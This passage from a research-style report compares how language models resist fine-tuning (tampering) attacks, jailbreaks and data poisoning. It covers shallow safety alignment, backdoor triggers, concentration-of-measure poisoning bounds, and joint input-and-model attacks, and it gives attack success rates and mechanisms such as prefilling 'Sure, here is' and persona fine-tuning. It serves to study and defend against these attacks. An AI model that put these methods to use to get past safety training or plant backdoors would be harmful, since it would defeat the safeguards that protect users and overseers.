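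As a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an input attack that the researchers who built the models could not see. Fine-tuning attacks matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The success of pruning and benign fine-tuning attacks still correlated with its success, but less strongly than with that of the public attacks. When the institute used its own biology questions, most tampering attacks predicted little about the results after Che and colleagues accounted for each model's accuracy on the original questions.

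The pattern has not been proven, and it seems to depend on a safeguard that fine-tuning can undo. On the original Llama model, which had no unlearning, the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack reached only 0.71.

Tampering results also improved predictions of the worst input attack. With four attacks as predictors, the fit rose from 0.77 to 0.83 (1 would be perfect) when the four included tampering attacks. Tampering results did not help predict the average input attack, probably because input attacks are so similar that one predicts another well.

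### Eight training runs and one base model

The 65 models provide much less evidence than 65 independent ones would, because 64 of them come from eight training runs and models saved from the same run have a lot in common. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

Including models saved at different points in training could also create a correlation by itself. An early model that still scores 0.65 on the dangerous questions has lost little performance that an attack could recover, while a later one that scores 0.26 has lost a lot. Both kinds of attack would then seem to work better on later models, even if they had nothing else in common. Weighting by unlearning score makes early models count for less, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

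All the models also derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the relationship might not hold between models from different developers, which are the ones the appliance company has to compare.

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one meant to comply with everything. Fine-tuning was more successful than the best input attack on the eight, but there was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and input attacks. With only nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. The success of tampering did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a jailbreak over several messages.

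In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on these results, Casper (2025) argued that tamper resistance should be a priority because it is a step toward wider robustness. The experiments support using tampering to stress-test all models, including those whose weights stay private. They give less support to the idea that making a model resist hostile fine-tuning would also make it resist hostile prompts, because the results for hostile fine-tuning differed from those for the other attacks.

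### Safety training that covers only the opening words

If weaknesses to prompts and fine-tuning do go together, they may have a common cause. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, propose that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

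If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the model almost never gives the harmful answer, but an attack that gets past the first token will usually succeed.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model Qi and colleagues studied most, began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though it had no safety training. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin its answers. They also found that the chat and base models' next-token probabilities in harmful answers differed by far the most in the first few tokens.

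Several attacks may work because they change the first few tokens of the model's answer. GCG usually searches for a string that makes the model open with something like "Sure, here is", and hostile fine-tuning can succeed by changing the same tokens. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four gradient steps and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer.

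To test the explanation, they trained the chat model on artificial answers that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal after up to 100 tokens. The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Original model | After deeper safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
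| GCG (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Trying many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The deeper training also reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data. It lowered the success rates of hostile fine-tuning in several cases, but the model remained vulnerable. The defense against input attacks therefore gave only partial protection against fine-tuning, as expected if the shared cause is one of several.

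Qi and colleagues designed a different remedy for fine-tuning, which limits how far training can change the first five tokens. If training has made a token ρ times as likely as it was in the original model, the new loss multiplies that token's gradient by

2 / (1 + ρ^β)

where β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its gradient shrinks to 2% of normal if it is the second token, but only to 89% if it is the sixth.

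The new loss lowered the success rate of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. It also weakened a backdoor trained with 100 harmful examples containing a trigger and 100 refusals. The trigger worked 90.9% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9% with the new loss. The protected Llama model scored 37.4% on mathematics problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

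A provider could build this defence into its fine-tuning service, but the defence cannot protect open-weight models. The backdoor result is the closest to the appliance company's problem, because the company itself would run the training on an outsider's records. But that result covers only backdoors that replace a refusal. An answer that recommends a fraudulent repair site can begin with the same words as an honest one, so protecting its first five tokens would not prevent it.

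Later studies mostly support the idea that safety training is shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented preference data in stages and nearly tripled how strongly models suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. This also helped against attacks that supply the start of the model's response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the success of both input and fine-tuning attacks to what models fail to learn about later tokens.

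However, there are other possible common causes. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that refusals depend on a small fraction of a model's neurons, or on a single direction in its activations. It also cites a theory that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. These explanations may be compatible, but they suggest different defences. For example, deepening the safety training might not help if a single direction still controlled every refusal.

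### A mathematical limit on both kinds of robustness

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, derive limits on both kinds of robustness from a mathematical fact called concentration of measure. For example, if you toss 100 fair coins, the chance of 60 or more heads is only about 3%, but a typical result has about 50 heads, so turning over about ten coins is usually enough to reach 60. More generally, when something consists of many independent parts, almost every outcome is a few changes away from any group of outcomes that isn't extremely rare.

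Let N be the number of independent parts and q the probability of a bad outcome without an attack. An attacker can then produce the bad outcome in all but a share γ of cases by changing at most

√(N × ln(1/(q × γ)))

parts. For a hostile input, the parts belong to the input and the bad outcome is a mistake by the finished classifier. If an image had 10,000 independent pixels and the classifier were wrong 1% of the time, changing 304 pixels would be enough to cause a mistake on 99% of images.

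For poisoning, the parts are the training examples. Suppose the company's 5,000 examples were independent and had a 1% chance of producing an unacceptable model. An attacker could raise that chance to 99% by replacing 215 of them (4.3%), even if every replacement had a correct label. With 50,000 examples, replacing 679 (1.4%) would be enough. A follow-up, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), showed that an attacker can find such changes in a reasonable computing time.

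The theorem requires the poisoner to see the whole training set before choosing what to replace, which few outsiders can do. It also assumes independence, but words in a sentence are far from independent. Finally, the formula gives no limit for a bad outcome that genuine data could never produce, because q is then zero. This would be the case if no collection of real support chats would teach the assistant to obey a secret trigger.

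Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem does not imply that weakness to one kind of attack predicts weakness to the other. The same inequality applies to both, but with separate values of N and q. A classifier might make many mistakes on test inputs even though its training procedure almost never produces a classifier worse than usual. The theorem shows that neither kind of robustness can be perfect under its assumptions, which is compatible with any ranking of real models.

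### Fine-tuning attacks that work in different ways

A common cause for both weaknesses would be more plausible if attacks of the same kind worked in the same way. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. One trained the model on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other on ten examples that taught it to introduce itself as an obedient assistant before answering. Both raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

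Leong and colleagues tested whether the model still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. At each layer, they took the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request and measured how well this direction separated new ones. In the original model, the separation was clear from about the 14th layer to the last. After training on harmful answers, it became much weaker beyond the 19th layer. After the change of identity, it hardly differed from the original, so that model still distinguished the two kinds of request internally but complied with the harmful ones.

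They then had the attacked models continue from the opening of a refusal. Even when that opening was 50 tokens long, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without it. This is a problem for the simplest version of the shallow-training explanation, since a much shorter opening had made an untrained base model almost completely safe. Fine-tuning attacks evidently change more than the opening tokens, though they may change those most.

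The study compared fine-tuning attacks only with each other, so it does not show that they differ from jailbreaks. Some may resemble particular jailbreaks. In Chua and colleagues' tests of HARC, prompts that gave the model a persona also left its harmfulness signal strong while weakening its refusal signal. A persona in the prompt and an identity taught by fine-tuning might therefore have more in common than two fine-tuning attacks do. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and measurements. If it is right, evaluators would predict a model's weaknesses better by grouping attacks by their effects inside the model than by whether they happen in training or in use.

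### A hostile input combined with a poisoned model

The two kinds of attack can also interact even if weakness to one doesn't predict weakness to the other. Besides the trade-off described earlier, Pang and colleagues measured the effect of one attacker changing both the input and the model. Their method alternates between adjusting the input to suit the current model and retraining the model to suit the new input.

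One experiment on images of skin lesions limited each change to a fifth of the reference amount on its scale. Changing only the input gave the attacker's chosen diagnosis an average probability of about 0.25, and changing only the model gave it about 0.4. Changing both gave it more than 0.8, which is more than the sum of the two.

Their geometric explanation is that an attack on the input moves an image across the boundary between two diagnoses, while an attack on the model bends the boundary around the image. If the image moves part of the way toward the boundary, a smaller bulge is enough, and it misclassifies fewer other images. In many dimensions, a slightly lower bulge has a much smaller volume. For a shallow bulge in 99 dimensions, reducing the height by 5% removes about 92% of the volume (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

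On the skin images, adversarial training after the poisoning kept the success rate of an ordinary input attack below 40%, but the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time with input changes 30 times smaller. A developer who tested only ordinary input attacks would have thought the retrained model much safer than it was.

These models were image classifiers, and the attacker controlled both the model and the input. The results do not mean that a poisoned model is easier for other people to attack. For the appliance company, the risk comes from someone who can both add training records and talk to the finished assistant. Testing the assistant's training data and prompts separately might reveal only a small weakness in each and miss what such a person could do with both.

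### What follows for poisoning by an outsider

The company might still learn something about poisoning from a tampering test, because a hostile customer could choose any poisoned dataset that an outsider could create. If the customer can also use the company's training settings and train for at least as many steps, then tampering can do at least as much harm in the worst case as poisoning, on the same measure of harm. A model that no fine-tuning could corrupt would therefore also be safe from poisoned fine-tuning data.

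In practice, tampering tests help very little in predicting weakness to poisoning. If a tampering attack fails, a poisoned dataset might still do more harm. If it succeeds, that is little evidence that an outsider who controls 50 of 5,000 records could do the same, because the hostile customer chose all the data. Every model in TamperBench failed badly under tampering, but some may be easier to poison than others. The two kinds of test may also measure different harms, such as recovering knowledge of biology and obeying a hidden trigger.

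An evaluator who finds that a model resists jailbreaks should leave the estimate of its poisoning robustness roughly unchanged. Representation rerouting held the best input attack to 0.28, but tampering reached 0.66, so a model can resist hostile prompts and still lose its safeguards after a few gradient steps. Poor results against hostile inputs might justify slightly more suspicion, but they are mainly a reason to run a poisoning test.

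Researchers could test this because Che and colleagues released 64 of their models. They could fine-tune each one twice on the same support chats, with and without 50 poisoned records, and add the difference in harm to the grid as a twelfth column. The eight models from each run are related and could exaggerate the result, so researchers would have to predict that column for an unlearning method left out of the analysis. A good prediction would still apply only to versions of one Llama model, so they would then need to repeat the test on models from other developers.
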